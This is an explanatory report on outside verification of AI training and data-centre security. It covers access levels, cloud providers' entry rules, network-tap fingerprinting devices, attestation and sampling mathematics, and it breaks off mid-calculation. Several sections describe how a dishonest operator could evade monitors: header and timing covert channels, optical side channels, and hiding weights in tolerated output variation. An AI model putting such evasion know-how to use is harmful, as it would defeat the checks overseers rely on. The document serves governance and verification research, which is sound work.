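# Physical access to AI hardware for independent checks of training and data-centre security

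## What physical access means and what outsiders would check with it

Physical access to AI hardware means permission to enter the building where an AI system runs and to attach, open, replace or test the equipment there. Few people outside the companies that own the machines have it. Outside researchers usually work over a network connection, either sending questions to a model or renting a server by the hour and logging in. That is enough for much research on how models behave, but some proposed checks rely on instruments fixed to the machines. Governments or auditors might one day use these checks to confirm how a company trained a model or how well it guards one. Such checking is usually called verification, which the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* defines broadly as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another.

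*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes one such instrument, a device that sits on every cable between a data centre and the outside world and records a short fingerprint of all the data that passes. An auditor can later pick some fingerprints, have the operator submit the original data to a secure facility, and check whether the work the operator declared accounts for it. The aim is to make it infeasible to run secret work in the cluster and carry the results out through those cables. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a modest sum for parts. A researcher who wants to test the device could probably afford that, but she also needs a cluster whose owner will let her unplug a cable and put the device in between. Renting servers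 would not help, however many she rented, because she would get only a login and could not enter the hall where the provider keeps the cables.

### Levels of access

The model interface is the form of access furthest from the hardware. A researcher sends text to a model and gets text back. She can measure how the model answers, but she has to rely on the company to tell her which version answered and on what machine.

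A virtual machine is a share of a server that the provider's software presents to the customer as a complete computer. The customer can install programs and run and time her own models, but she sees only as much of the hardware as the provider's software shows her. Bare metal removes that layer. The customer controls the whole server and, according to the hosting vendor ServerMO's description of its own product, gets direct access to the PCIe lanes, which connect the accelerators to the rest of the machine. The provider still operates and guards the building. A tool from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis shows roughly how much of a provider's security a customer can test with either kind of access. It compares the software on the rented machine with a list of versions that have known vulnerabilities. SemiAnalysis calls this a small subset of its full analysis, and it also interviews customers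 and providers.

With colocation, the customer brings the machines and rents only the space. Lucid Computing, a start-up that sells verification technology, runs a *Lab Access Program* that offers researchers room in one cabinet in a working data centre in Sunnyvale, California. They can install monitoring equipment, visit the site and learn how cable paths, access controls and maintenance windows work in practice. In return, they must promise to publish something. But the programme does not guarantee any accelerators and has no fast training network, and Lucid itself calls the site the wrong place to measure what a cluster-scale job looks like from outside. This is a general drawback of colocation for verification research, because tenants may do nearly anything to their own equipment but can't study a cluster unless they can afford to bring one.

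On a supervised visit, an outsider enters the operator's facility under escort. The visitor can look around, ask questions and perhaps read records, but attaches no equipment. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a version of this for data: a representative of the checking party reads the material in a controlled room and leaves with only what they can remember, while the operator watches for attempts to extract more than the check requires. It also suggests that an AI agent might eventually do the reading, because the parties could get much stronger guarantees about what the agent passes on.

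Our researcher needs hands-on access to an operator's own machines. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes such an arrangement. A government-funded research institute has agreed to host Lucid's devices on two servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 accelerators, inside a cluster that runs live work. The institute also directs a red team that tries to defeat the devices, and Lucid does not see the test plan in advance. The planned attacks include falsifying power readings and swapping the memory chip that holds a server's start-up code. Some of this can't be done with only a login.

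This section orders the types of access by how close they bring an outsider to an operator's working machines, but closer access does not always bring more freedom. An escorted visitor has far less control over software than a bare-metal customer, and may only look at the kinds of equipment that a colocation tenant can open up.

### The parts of a cluster

An accelerator is a chip built for the calculations used to train and run AI models. A server holds several accelerators along with ordinary processors and memory. Servers stack in a rack, and racks form larger groups that engineers call pods or scalable units. A cluster is the whole set, linked closely enough to work on one job.

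Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* divides the traffic in such a cluster into external and internal. The external (north-south) network carries users' requests, the model's answers, diagnostics and administrators' logins. Internal (east-west) traffic stays inside the building and runs over two networks. Servers use the storage network to read training data and to load or save the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Accelerators use the compute network to exchange intermediate results, which lets thousands of chips behave like one processor. The compute network moves far more data than the external one and tolerates much less delay, so an instrument that does no harm on an external cable could slow a training run if fitted inside. Operators tend to use copper cable within a rack, over three to five metres at most, and optical fibre for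 longer distances. A simple splitter can divert some of the light in a fibre to an observer.

Cankaya adds that there is no standard layout. Some operators keep the networks physically apart and others run them through shared switches, so a checking party has to make sure that every path it cares about passes an instrument. If the operator is under suspicion, its own diagram is not enough to confirm this, and somebody has to trace the cables on site.

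The power supply and the firmware also matter for these checks. Accelerators draw more electricity when they work harder, so a power meter gives a rough independent estimate of how much computing a cluster did. The meter cannot show what the computing was for, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board points out. Firmware is the low-level software stored in a device that starts it up and controls it before any operating system loads. Someone who alters the firmware can change what the software running on top of it reports. In Lucid's design, a separate board checks the firmware before the server starts.

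### Provers, verifiers and their evidence

In writing on verification, the prover is the party that makes a claim about its computing, and the verifier is the party that checks it. In the case above, the prover runs the data centre and the verifier owns the device on the cable. Neither trusts the other. The verifier worries that the claim is false, and the prover worries that the check will expose model weights, customer data or trade secrets.

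In attestation, a chip signs a statement about its identity, its firmware and the software it has loaded. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk, explains that attestation can confirm that a chip is a genuine Nvidia chip with the latest security updates. It adds that confidential computing builds on attestation to create a trusted execution environment inside the accelerator. This is a protected area meant to keep data and code hidden even from the machine's operator, while letting an outsider verify which code runs in it. A developer could load a private model and an evaluator could load private test questions. Both would review the code beforehand and learn only the final result. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers some uses of this kind already possible, but doubts that the secrecy would hold against everything a state could do.

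Commitments require less trust in the prover's chips. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file that gives it too. A prover who hands over a file's hash has therefore committed to its contents without showing them. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the verifier receives only signed hashes while the prover keeps the data, and the verifier later demands a random sample to examine in a secure environment. Someone may then rerun the sampled work on another machine to check whether it gives the declared result, which is called recomputation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) places that step in a data centre that all parties trust not to leak.

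If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier draws *k* records at random, the chance of catching at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Cankaya and colleagues give the example of one false record in a thousand, where 3,200 draws have a 96% chance of finding one, however much traffic passed through the cable. The formula does not cover data that never reached the device. Data sent through a second cable or a hidden radio leaves no fingerprint to sample, and Cankaya and colleagues assume that someone monitors the building well enough to rule these out.

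Information can also leak through the cable itself. A side channel is an unintended path by which information leaves a machine, such as its power use or the timing of its messages. For example, an optical link may carry its official data in the brightness of the light while someone encodes more in the polarisation, which an observer who measures only brightness will miss. A dishonest prover could use a side channel to get results past the device, or a dishonest verifier could use one to learn things the prover never agreed to share.

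### What an outsider may want to check

The first kind of claim is about what a cluster spent its time on, especially training. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that builds verification equipment, gives the examples that certain machines only served a finished model and did no training, or that a training run followed an agreed set of code and data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates the task of confirming that the declared work happened as declared from the task of confirming that nothing undeclared happened alongside it. The device on the outside cables is mainly for the second task, which an operator could fail even after passing the first. Baker and colleagues list a version of this task inside the cluster as an open problem. There, the verifier has the data passing between accelerators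 and must establish that they ran only the claimed workload.

An evaluation tests what a model can do, such as how much it would help someone obtain a weapon of mass destruction. A researcher can often run one through the model interface, without physical access to the hardware. Physical access becomes relevant when she has to show that the model she tested is the one the company uses, or when the company will not share the weights and she will not share the questions.

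Outsiders would also check the facility's security, including whether a thief could copy the weights or an intruder could tamper with a server without leaving a trace. Locks, seals, cameras, staff procedures and firmware all affect this. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) treats security separately from the other two kinds of check, with different headings for assessing a system, verifying claims about it and securing it. The separation is useful in theory, but in a real data centre the checks depend on each other. For example, a fingerprint of the outside traffic is of little use if nobody has checked the building for other routes by which data could leave.

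### Why demand grew in 2026

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They argue that companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition keeps any single company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but do not ask for a pause. A day later the blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatories and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the text. The letter does not mention data centres or instruments, and Fortune (2026) called its language slightly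 vague. The link to hardware is a natural inference, because a company that slows down needs some way of knowing that its rivals have done so too. Amodo, which has an interest in building the equipment, made this link explicitly. In November, Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed a scheme in which AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing between research, customers and other uses, and an independent auditor verifies the figures.

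### Checking a developer and trying out a method

An auditor checking such figures would be dealing with a real developer that has valuable weights, confidential customers and possibly a motive to cheat. The cluster might hold 100,000 accelerators, the scale for which Cankaya and colleagues intend their device. Such an audit is unlikely soon. In a working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed, Baker and colleagues judge that technical checks like these will probably remain open to circumvention until research advances substantially. They call for small trusted clusters, pilot programmes and red teams to advance that research.

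Researchers who only want to test a method are asking for much less. They can train an open model on public data, so there is no secret to protect. They can keep an exact record of what the machines did, then slip in an extra job and see whether the instrument detects it. Because they know what the machines ran, they can count the misses and false alarms, which an auditor at a real developer could not do. Some of this work has begun. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* mentions two prototypes with physical taps, by Ulyssean in 2025 and Amodo in 2026, and Cankaya wants further pilots, starting with a cluster that only serves a finished model.

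People propose publicly hosted clusters, run by a government body, national laboratory, university or publicly funded institute, mainly for trials of this second sort. These differ from the neutral data centres in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief, which rival parties would jointly build and guard to handle each other's most sensitive computations. A university machine room is far less secure, but harmless work doesn't need that level of protection. The trade-off is scale. Lucid Computing concedes that its sixteen accelerators are not a frontier cluster and that nobody has solved the step from two servers to a hundred thousand accelerators.

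## Why commercial cloud providers keep outsiders away from the machines

Researchers who want to test an instrument might start with the companies that already rent them servers. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google run the largest general-purpose clouds, and a newer group of firms, called neoclouds, rents out little except accelerators. All of them sell outsiders time on their machines, but physical access is much harder to get, and the companies' own documents only partly explain why.

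### Who may enter

Under AWS's *Data Center Controls*, an employee who wants to enter a data centre must give a business reason and name the part of the building they need to reach, and permission expires after a set time. Outsiders need an AWS employee to apply for them, also with a business reason, and staff escort them on site. The Register's *AWS CISO needs permission to visit his data centres* (2012) reports that even Stephen Schmidt, then AWS's chief information security officer, said he needed a vice-president's permission to visit.

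Microsoft is more willing to accept visitors, including tour groups. They must first sign a non-disclosure agreement and get approval from the data centre's management, and an escort stays with them throughout. Anyone going onto the data-centre floor passes a full-body metal screening on the way in and out. Microsoft restricts equipment more tightly than people. Only approved devices may go onto the floor, and even maintenance equipment needs management's approval. Microsoft also forbids taking photographs or plugging a phone into a machine. A researcher could perhaps see a cluster on a tour, but Microsoft publishes no procedure for attaching an instrument to one.

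Google lets only approved employees with specific roles onto the data-centre floor, according to a security overview last updated in July 2024. Google said in a blog post that about one percent of its staff ever visit a data centre, and its *Frequently asked questions* rules out public tours. Some outsiders probably enter the buildings, because a copy of Google contract terms on Law Insider, a website that collects contracts, allows for authorised visitors as well as employees and contractors, though the copy may be out of date.

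The specialised firms appear to divide responsibility in the same way. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) cites documents from CoreWeave, a large neocloud, alongside those of AWS and Google. It describes an arrangement in which the provider guards the premises and lets only approved personnel reach the hardware for management and maintenance, while the customer is responsible for its own software, data and staff.

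None of these published rules mentions researchers, though an older AWS white paper says customers cannot visit, and Google's rule for the data-centre floor has the same effect. At other providers, a researcher would need an employee to sponsor her and a business reason that management accepts, and an experiment that mainly benefits regulators is unlikely to provide that reason. Even with both, she would be allowed only to enter under escort, not to handle the machines.

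### Reasons that providers give

Providers mostly cite the protection of customers' data. In 2012 Joe Kava, then senior director of Google's data centres, told reporters that the company received dozens if not hundreds of requests for tours. SecurityWeek quotes him as saying Google refused them because the security and privacy of users' data came first. Google still gives security as its reason.

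Protecting customers' data is a particularly strong reason to keep outsiders away from cloud machines, because many customers share the equipment. Microsoft acknowledges that data from different customers may sit on the same physical hardware, so somebody who opens one server might reach the data of several companies that never agreed to a visit. A researcher who wants to attach a monitoring device to the network can avoid part of the problem by renting a whole server and running only public data on it, but the switches and cables she needs to tap may still carry other customers' traffic. AWS lists network tapping, along with theft, among the physical attacks that its data-centre security is meant to reduce, and a guard can't easily tell a researcher's tap from a spy's.

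Schmidt gave The Register another reason in 2012, saying that "tours are not instructive" because there are only so many ways to set up and secure a data centre, and these are well documented. That may be a fair answer to a customer who wants reassurance, but someone finding out whether a new device works needs measurements that no document contains yet.

### Reasons that others infer

Several other explanations are plausible, but the providers' access rules do not offer them as grounds for refusing entry.

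Security certification is one reason cloud providers keep outsiders away from the machines. To obtain its certificates, AWS has to follow set rules, and outside auditors check that it does. An unusual visitor with unusual equipment would give those auditors more to examine. But AWS already has a process for admitting third parties, so a supervised experiment would not obviously break the rules, and the added burden would be mostly paperwork.

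Uptime is probably a more serious concern. AWS keeps spare capacity and backup power to meet its availability commitments when something fails. A faulty device on a shared cable could interrupt service for customers who had no part in the experiment, and the provider would be accountable to them. It would want the researcher to accept liability for the damage, but a university or small non-profit might be unable to.

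Providers may also want to hide how they build. AWS restricts both entry to its data centres and information about them to staff and contractors with a business need, according to its *Nitro System security in context*. Google designs some of its own servers and network equipment, and in 2011 a journalist inferred in eWeek's *Google Shows Data Center Security Following Facebook Open Compute* that Google's secrecy protected its designs from rivals. Schmidt's remark that the methods are well documented is some evidence against this motive, but he was talking about securing a building, and a company could regard the layout of a large AI cluster as much more valuable.

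It is harder to tell how much vendor warranties matter. A provider might worry that the manufacturer would refuse to repair a server after an outsider had opened it, but neither AWS nor Microsoft mentions warranties in its access rules. Whether the worry is justified depends on each purchase contract.

Firmware security is a better-documented reason for caution. Microsoft inspects equipment entering and leaving its data centres to confirm that nobody has altered the firmware or components. Google puts its own security chips, called Titan, into its machines to identify legitimate devices and their start-up code. An experiment that replaces a memory chip or changes start-up code would interfere with what these controls protect. Manufacturers also sign much of their firmware, so that a device rejects any version without the right signature. An outside researcher could not load her own monitoring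 code onto such a device without the manufacturer's help.

Changes made during an experiment can also remain after it ends. SemiAnalysis describes data processing units, network cards with their own processor, memory and operating system, which providers use to keep customers' traffic apart. When a provider wipes a server and reinstalls its software for the next customer, the card keeps its old software. After lending out a server for hands-on tests, a provider would therefore have to restore the card separately and check the other components before it could safely rent the machine to anyone else.

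Providers also worry about embarrassment. SemiAnalysis reported that it could see other customers' machines from inside one provider's network. The provider's marketing team twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or rephrase the sentence because it might harm the brand. SemiAnalysis corrected a date but kept the finding. A provider that invites a red team to test its locks and seals risks similar publicity and gains little unless its customers demand such tests.

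### The cost of withdrawn servers

The revenue that a provider would lose is easy to estimate. Suppose it takes two servers, with eight accelerators each, out of service for 30 days:

16 accelerators × 24 hours × 30 days = 11,520 accelerator-hours

The provider therefore loses $11,520 for every dollar of the hourly price per accelerator. Prices vary with the chip and the length of the contract, but at an assumed $3 per accelerator-hour, the provider would lose $34,560 if it could otherwise have rented out every hour. A funded research project could pay that. If the project instead rents the servers for the month at the usual price, the provider loses no rent, and the extra cost is the staff time needed to supervise the work and restore the machines.

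Experiments on shared equipment can disrupt many more machines. If a faulty tap stopped a cluster of 100,000 accelerators for an hour, it would waste almost nine times as many accelerator-hours as the month-long trial on two servers. Lost revenue is therefore a weak reason to refuse an experiment on a few isolated machines, but a strong reason to refuse one on the cables of a large working cluster, which is the kind verification researchers ultimately need.

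### What providers offer instead

According to the older AWS white paper, customers cannot visit to see the protection for themselves, so AWS gives them reports from outside auditors. A common form is the SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls over areas such as security and availability. The fuller version, called Type 2, also covers how well the controls worked over a period of months.

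External auditors do enter the buildings. AWS says they check more than 2,600 requirements over the year. Depending on the certificate, they may interview staff about the disposal of storage devices, review camera footage, observe entrances and hallways, and test electronic locks. These physical inspections show that a provider can admit outsiders without giving up its security.

Auditors check that the company follows the rules for a certificate. Their report might show that the locks worked and that staff destroyed old drives properly, but not what any customer computed, whether a power meter could reveal a hidden training run, or whether the operator's diagram shows every cable leaving the hall. Readers of the audit report cannot choose a different test. A good report also does not mean that the site could resist a determined government. Heim and colleagues judge that a security-conscious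 provider and a careful customer would together probably stop most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not well-resourced experts such as state-backed hacking groups.

The second substitute is remote attestation, which Google sells as part of its Confidential Computing service. It is stronger than an auditor's report on the point it covers, because the customer gets signed evidence about her own job while it runs. But it covers only the machines that take part, so a signed statement from one accelerator gives no information about an accelerator that isn't taking part or a cable that bypasses the official network. Attestation also depends on the chip protecting its signing key from people who can open the server, and researchers have broken that protection in some products.

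AWS says its Nitro System, the hardware and software beneath its virtual machines, gives nobody, including its own staff, a way to log in to the servers or read the memory of a customer's virtual machine. This might reassure a company that fears a dishonest technician, but it is a problem for a verifier, because it would also stop AWS from looking into a customer's job to confirm what it was doing.

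The third substitute is a dedicated or bare-metal server. The customer still has to trust the provider about the state the previous customer left the hardware in, the network beyond the server, and everything else in the building.

### How much a customer can see from outside

SemiAnalysis's tests show that a knowledgeable customer with a login can sometimes bypass the separation between customers. Between April and July 2026, SemiAnalysis extensively tested 32 clusters from 25 providers, using publicly known weaknesses, some more than three years old. On some clusters the testers could see information about other customers, and on some they broke out of the software compartment meant to contain them. In the worst case they found a way to run their own code in another customer's environment, which they demonstrated on a second account they had set up for the purpose. The exposed information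 belonged to banks, universities, AI companies and a national intelligence agency, among others. Within the 90 days it allowed for fixes, SemiAnalysis either verified each one or received written confirmation from the provider.

Quality varied widely, even within one company. In one comparison, Microsoft's Azure passed all four software-version checks, while a lower-rated provider failed all four. In another Azure environment, however, the accelerator driver was older than the recommended minimum. A result from one cluster therefore does not carry over to a provider's other clusters.

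The machines that a provider lends to a tester may also be unusual. On one cluster, SemiAnalysis's four servers could not reach each other over the internal network but could find 80 machines on it. When the testers asked about a missing security key, the provider said it had not finished preparing the cluster for production because it had rushed to hand it over. Another provider could instead prepare its test cluster with special care.

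These tests can find faults but are poor at ruling them out. If our researcher can see another customer's machine, the separation between customers has failed, but if she sees nothing, the separation may be sound or she may have looked in the wrong place. The faults that SemiAnalysis describes are in software, firmware and network settings, and a login would not help anyone test the locks, seals or cameras.

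SemiAnalysis sells research on this market and benefits from attention to its ratings, but it showed the providers how to reproduce its findings, and many of the findings are specific enough to check. On one network, for example, the testers counted 532 machine names and endpoints, including other customers' machines.

### Large customers and colocation tenants

Customers with enough money can negotiate special terms. SemiAnalysis reports that leading AI companies rent whole bare-metal clusters and generally limit the operator to read-only access to its own systems. Governments get special terms too, although the published ones mainly restrict who else may enter. In AWS GovCloud (US), which is for government and other regulated work, AWS gives physical access only to employees whose US citizenship it has confirmed. A researcher renting two servers has no comparable bargaining power. Once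 a large AI company has rented a whole cluster, the provider may be unable to offer access to it without that company's consent.

Colocation avoids the negotiation, because the researcher owns the machines, and if an experiment goes wrong she mostly damages her own equipment.

AWS argues in *Drivers for Physical Separation Requirements* that a locked cage adds little protection against the most common attacks, which come over the network, through human error or from insiders. AWS has an obvious interest in customers choosing its shared cloud. Its argument is also only about keeping intruders out, and doesn't address the benefit that matters to an outside researcher, who could take measurements inside the cage.

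Her cage would be small, though. With two servers, she could test whether a tap records traffic correctly, but not whether thousands of taps stay synchronised or how often false alarms occur in a large hall where accelerators and cables fail every day.

She would also have only her own workloads to test on. She knows what her machines are running and will tend to design her instrument around it. A commercial cluster runs a changing mix of jobs, some tuned by their owners in ways she would not think of, so an instrument that perfectly separates training from other work in her cage might do badly there.

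Finally, a colocation tenant who tests an instrument on her own hardware faces no real adversary. Her colleagues could play the dishonest operator, but they would have a small budget, a few weeks and no control over the building. A company concealing a valuable training run could redesign its network, bribe staff or order modified components. Colocation is therefore suitable for testing whether an instrument works at all, but much less suitable for testing whether it would catch a capable cheat.

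### Letting the provider do the checking

The provider already has physical access to the machines, so it could perhaps check customers' work itself. Heim and colleagues propose this, modelled on banks, which governments require to identify customers and look for suspicious transactions. Cloud companies could do something similar for the few customers able to train the most advanced models. They would keep records, verify what customers declare and, if necessary, cut off access.

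Much of this requires no new equipment. A provider knows from its billing records how many accelerators a customer rented and for how long. If a customer rents *N* accelerators for *T* seconds, and each can perform at most *P* operations per second, the customer can't have performed more than *N* × *P* × *T* operations. Multiplying this limit by the fraction of peak speed that real jobs usually reach gives a more realistic estimate. A training run of 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in a since-revoked 2023 US executive order, would occupy tens of thousands of Nvidia H100 accelerators for about three months, and few customers rent on that scale.

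Providers often also collect more detailed data, including power use, network traffic and how busy each accelerator is. Heim and colleagues learned from six interviews with commercial providers that companies use such data to improve their services. Testers from SemiAnalysis found evidence of such collection at one provider, where a badly configured monitoring system let them read live figures on accelerator use, and on traffic between accelerators, for every customer.

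Large training runs should stand out in these data because they would keep tens of thousands of accelerators steadily busy, exchanging data in regular patterns with little traffic to the outside. Heim and colleagues cite work on more than 3,000 accelerator jobs from MIT, in which software trained on such measurements distinguished ten kinds of model with 95% accuracy. They do not expect the same result in a commercial cloud, because researchers had created most of the jobs themselves on a narrow range of hardware. Even a 5% error rate could mean too many false reports to a regulator. A customer could also disguise a job by making it run more slowly, or divide it among several providers.

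A cloud provider normally cannot see a customer's code or data, so it cannot confirm which dataset a model was trained on or whether a safety evaluation took place. Heim and colleagues hope that trusted execution environments will eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing their code or data, but in 2024 they considered this unproven in ordinary commercial use.

The main objection is that regulators would then have to trust the provider. Heim and colleagues accept that providers would need oversight too, and suggest spot checks, licences and protection for whistleblowers. They worry most about cases where the provider and the AI developer are the same company, as at Google, or have close financial ties, as Microsoft had with OpenAI and Amazon had with Anthropic at the time. The provider and the developer then both gain from rapid progress and have a strong incentive to agree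 on a false report.

The proposal to rely on cloud providers' reports is weakest where the stakes are highest, when a company trains its own model in its own data centre. An independent cloud company might report honestly on a customer it could afford to lose, but a company's report on itself is only another claim by the party being checked. To check that claim, a regulator would want readings from an instrument the company does not control, and would need the company's permission, or a law, to install one.

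## Which checks need hands-on access, according to design studies

A regulator who wants readings from an instrument the company does not control can choose from many designs but few working devices. Most of the evidence is engineering analysis of how a check would run, how an operator could cheat and what equipment would prevent it. This analysis is good evidence on whether a check needs somebody in the building, because that depends mainly on where the data and electricity flow, but it is much weaker evidence on whether the check would catch a determined cheat.

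### Four tasks and six layers

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. The verifier has to confirm that declared work happened as the operator described it, and that the models, data and code involved comply with the rules, for example that a model passed a required safety test. It also has to confirm that the declared clusters did no other large-scale work, and that nobody runs a large cluster in secret. Large-scale means thousands of high-end accelerators working for several months, so the scheme excludes small projects by design.

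A cheat needs to evade only one of these checks and will presumably pick the easiest. If three of the checks would each catch 90% of violations but the fourth would catch only 10%, the whole scheme would catch about 10%.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each layer is a set of related methods that covers all four tasks, so that one could still work after another had failed:

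1. security features built into the accelerators, which record and sign what each chip ran
2. network taps, which copy data passing between chips or servers
3. analogue sensors, which measure quantities such as power draw and temperature
4. whistleblower programmes for staff
5. interviews with staff
6. national intelligence work

The tap and sensor layers require someone to install equipment in the data centre. Built-in chip features need no new equipment, but they still require visits because an operator who owns the chips can try to tamper with them. Unless the chips are completely tamper-proof, inspectors have to examine a random sample.

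The three layers that depend on people need no instruments and could start soonest. Baker and colleagues are unsure how well these layers would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors and Google's Gemini paper lists 1,254, and it is hard to keep a secret among that many people. AI companies may need fewer people as they automate more of the work.

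In the sensor layer, the verifier estimates from power readings how much computing a cluster did, then checks whether the declared jobs account for it. Suppose an operator declares one job and says it used the whole cluster for a month. If an efficient version of that job needs only 80% of the cluster, the operator may have used the other 20% for something else, or may just have written slow code. To judge this, the verifier needs to estimate how fast the job could have run, which Baker and colleagues list as an open problem. Even with a good estimate, a small undeclared job could fall within the margin of error.

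Taps inside the cluster could reveal more, but they are harder to fit. To see everything that accelerators send each other, engineers would have to redesign or modify proprietary parts, some of which come in the same package as the chip. Taps further away are easier to install but miss some traffic.

Somebody then has to analyse the readings, and neither side wants to do that on the other's machines. Baker and colleagues call for trusted clusters to solve this problem. The verifier supplies and runs a small group of machines, so it can trust their results. The prover guards the room around them, where it can block radio signals, search people on their way out and limit how much information leaves.

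Baker and colleagues also suggest an order for the work, since the best security experts have little time. Developers would first build and pilot the equipment. Expert red teams would then try to defeat it, perhaps through an international competition or with help from intelligence agencies. Mass production would come last. It could be a very large job because accurate results might require a tap or sensor for every data-centre accelerator, and by one estimate Nvidia alone would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. One sensor per rack would be much cheaper but would increase the margin of error.

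### A fingerprinting device, step by step

Cankaya and colleagues propose one of the most detailed of these designs, a Secure Gateway Device for a data centre's outside cables.

Traffic from outside usually arrives encrypted, and a gateway at the edge of the data centre decrypts it before passing it to the internal network. The device sits just behind that gateway, where it can read the decrypted data. If the operator also encrypts internal traffic, the device records the encrypted version and the operator has to keep the keys.

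A dishonest operator could hide a message in the header at the start of each network packet, because the sender can choose some of its values freely. To prevent this, a component of the device called an active warden first overwrites those values with random numbers. So that neither side can pick the numbers alone, each side commits to a number in advance, both reveal their numbers, and the device combines the two. The warden also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could otherwise carry a message.

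A second component computes a hash for each group of packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier, along a separate optical fibre. A splitter on that fibre gives the prover a copy of the signal, so the prover can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving. The prover stores the original data for as long as the agreement requires.

When the verifier later challenges a random sample of the hashes, the prover submits the matching data to a protected facility, where machines rerun the declared computation.

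Cankaya and colleagues leave this rerunning out of their study, but Cankaya describes it in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. To repeat a computation exactly, the facility needs the model's weights, the software versions, the type of chip, how the operator split the model across chips, and the number of requests the chips processed together.

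The facility would contain at least three small clusters from different suppliers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All the clusters receive the same data, and a result leaves the facility only if they agree. If the prover can't produce the data, it fails the challenge. If the rerun gives a different result, the prover may have cheated or the equipment may have malfunctioned, so the parties investigate.

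Cankaya and colleagues describe the facility as a separate cluster, while the system overview favours a room on the prover's own site, so that confidential data never leaves the site, even in encrypted form. The on-site room protects secrets better, but every data centre would need its own high-security room.

Neither side has to trust the other's chips. The verifier relies on its own hash processor, and the prover relies on its own equipment to re-time the hashes before they leave. Each can watch the other's output through a splitter. Both must trust the splitters and one-way links, which contain no computing logic. The simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. Cankaya prefers this approach to developing a chip that rival states would both trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip without adding any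 circuits, by changing how the silicon is treated, and that even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal the change.

The design requires a lot of physical work because it does not rely on trust in the chips. The verifier installs the taps, along with sensors to detect suspicious radio signals and sounds. Guards or cameras continuously monitor the cables, the outside of the building, who enters and which devices they touch. Both sides inspect random samples of the optical parts and may take some to a laboratory and destroy them. Cankaya lists how to install the taps securely and how to power them as open questions, and a researcher with only a login could not work on either.

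There is also a large leak that the device does not close. AI models often choose their words partly at random, and tiny rounding differences between runs make an exact rerun difficult. An operator could hide data in whatever variation the verifier tolerates. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this at about 0.1 bits per token, a token being a word or part of a word. For a cluster of 200,000 accelerators that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, that gives:

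200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate an operator could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case, in which the cluster runs at full capacity and the operator controls every answer. By comparison, faked hardware failures would carry only about 1,000 bits a day. The main remedy is to make reruns exact, so that the verifier need not tolerate variation. Cankaya and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that this is possible with little loss of speed.

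They also say that nobody has validated the whole device. Their software simulation handled about 39 million bits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. They point to existing hardware that does similar scrubbing at the higher speed, so ordinary engineering may be enough to close the gap. A basic demonstration would need one server running a model, the device and one verification server. Our researcher could do that on a very small cluster if its owner let her rewire it.

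### How much to sample

The formula for random sampling also shows how much an operator could hide. Suppose the verifier reruns a fraction *f* of all recorded computations, and the operator has slipped in *k* undeclared ones. Each undeclared computation escapes with probability 1 − *f*, so the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If the verifier checks one computation in a thousand (*f* = 0.1%), its chance of catching an operator who hides computations is below 10% for 100 hidden computations, about 63% for 1,000, and about 95% for 3,000. Sampling is therefore likely to catch sustained cheating, such as a long training run, but likely to miss a few dangerous requests.

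The formula assumes that the verifier chooses each sample independently and at random, after the prover has committed to the records, so that the prover can't predict which ones will be checked. It also assumes that every undeclared computation leaves a record, and that one record can cover only a limited amount of work. Without that limit, the prover could fit a whole training run into a handful of records.

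Finally, the formula assumes that a check always detects a false record. If it detects one only half the time, the effective value of *f* halves, and the chance of catching 3,000 hidden computations drops from 95% to about 78%.

False alarms may be the harder problem in practice. The system overview uses the example of a fleet of 200,000 accelerators that answers 17 billion requests a day. Checking one request in a thousand would mean 17 million reruns a day. If one honest rerun in a million failed for technical reasons, the verifier would face 17 false alarms a day. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every fault as cheating. But if the verifier routinely excused faults, a cheat could pass off a violation as another fault. Design studies can only offer a guess at how often honest reruns fail, but trials on real machines could measure it.

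### Limits on bandwidth

The parties could instead try to make training impractical. Racks must exchange huge amounts of data to train a large model, but much less to answer users' questions in text. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explores external network equipment that would exploit this difference. In a strict version, somebody would disconnect the fast network between racks and limit the speed of the remaining cables. This also requires hands-on access, both to do the work and to check later that nobody has added another cable.

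Consider a model with one trillion parameters, the individual numbers in its weights, and a limit of 10 megabytes per second for each rack. At one byte per parameter, sending one full set of numbers takes:

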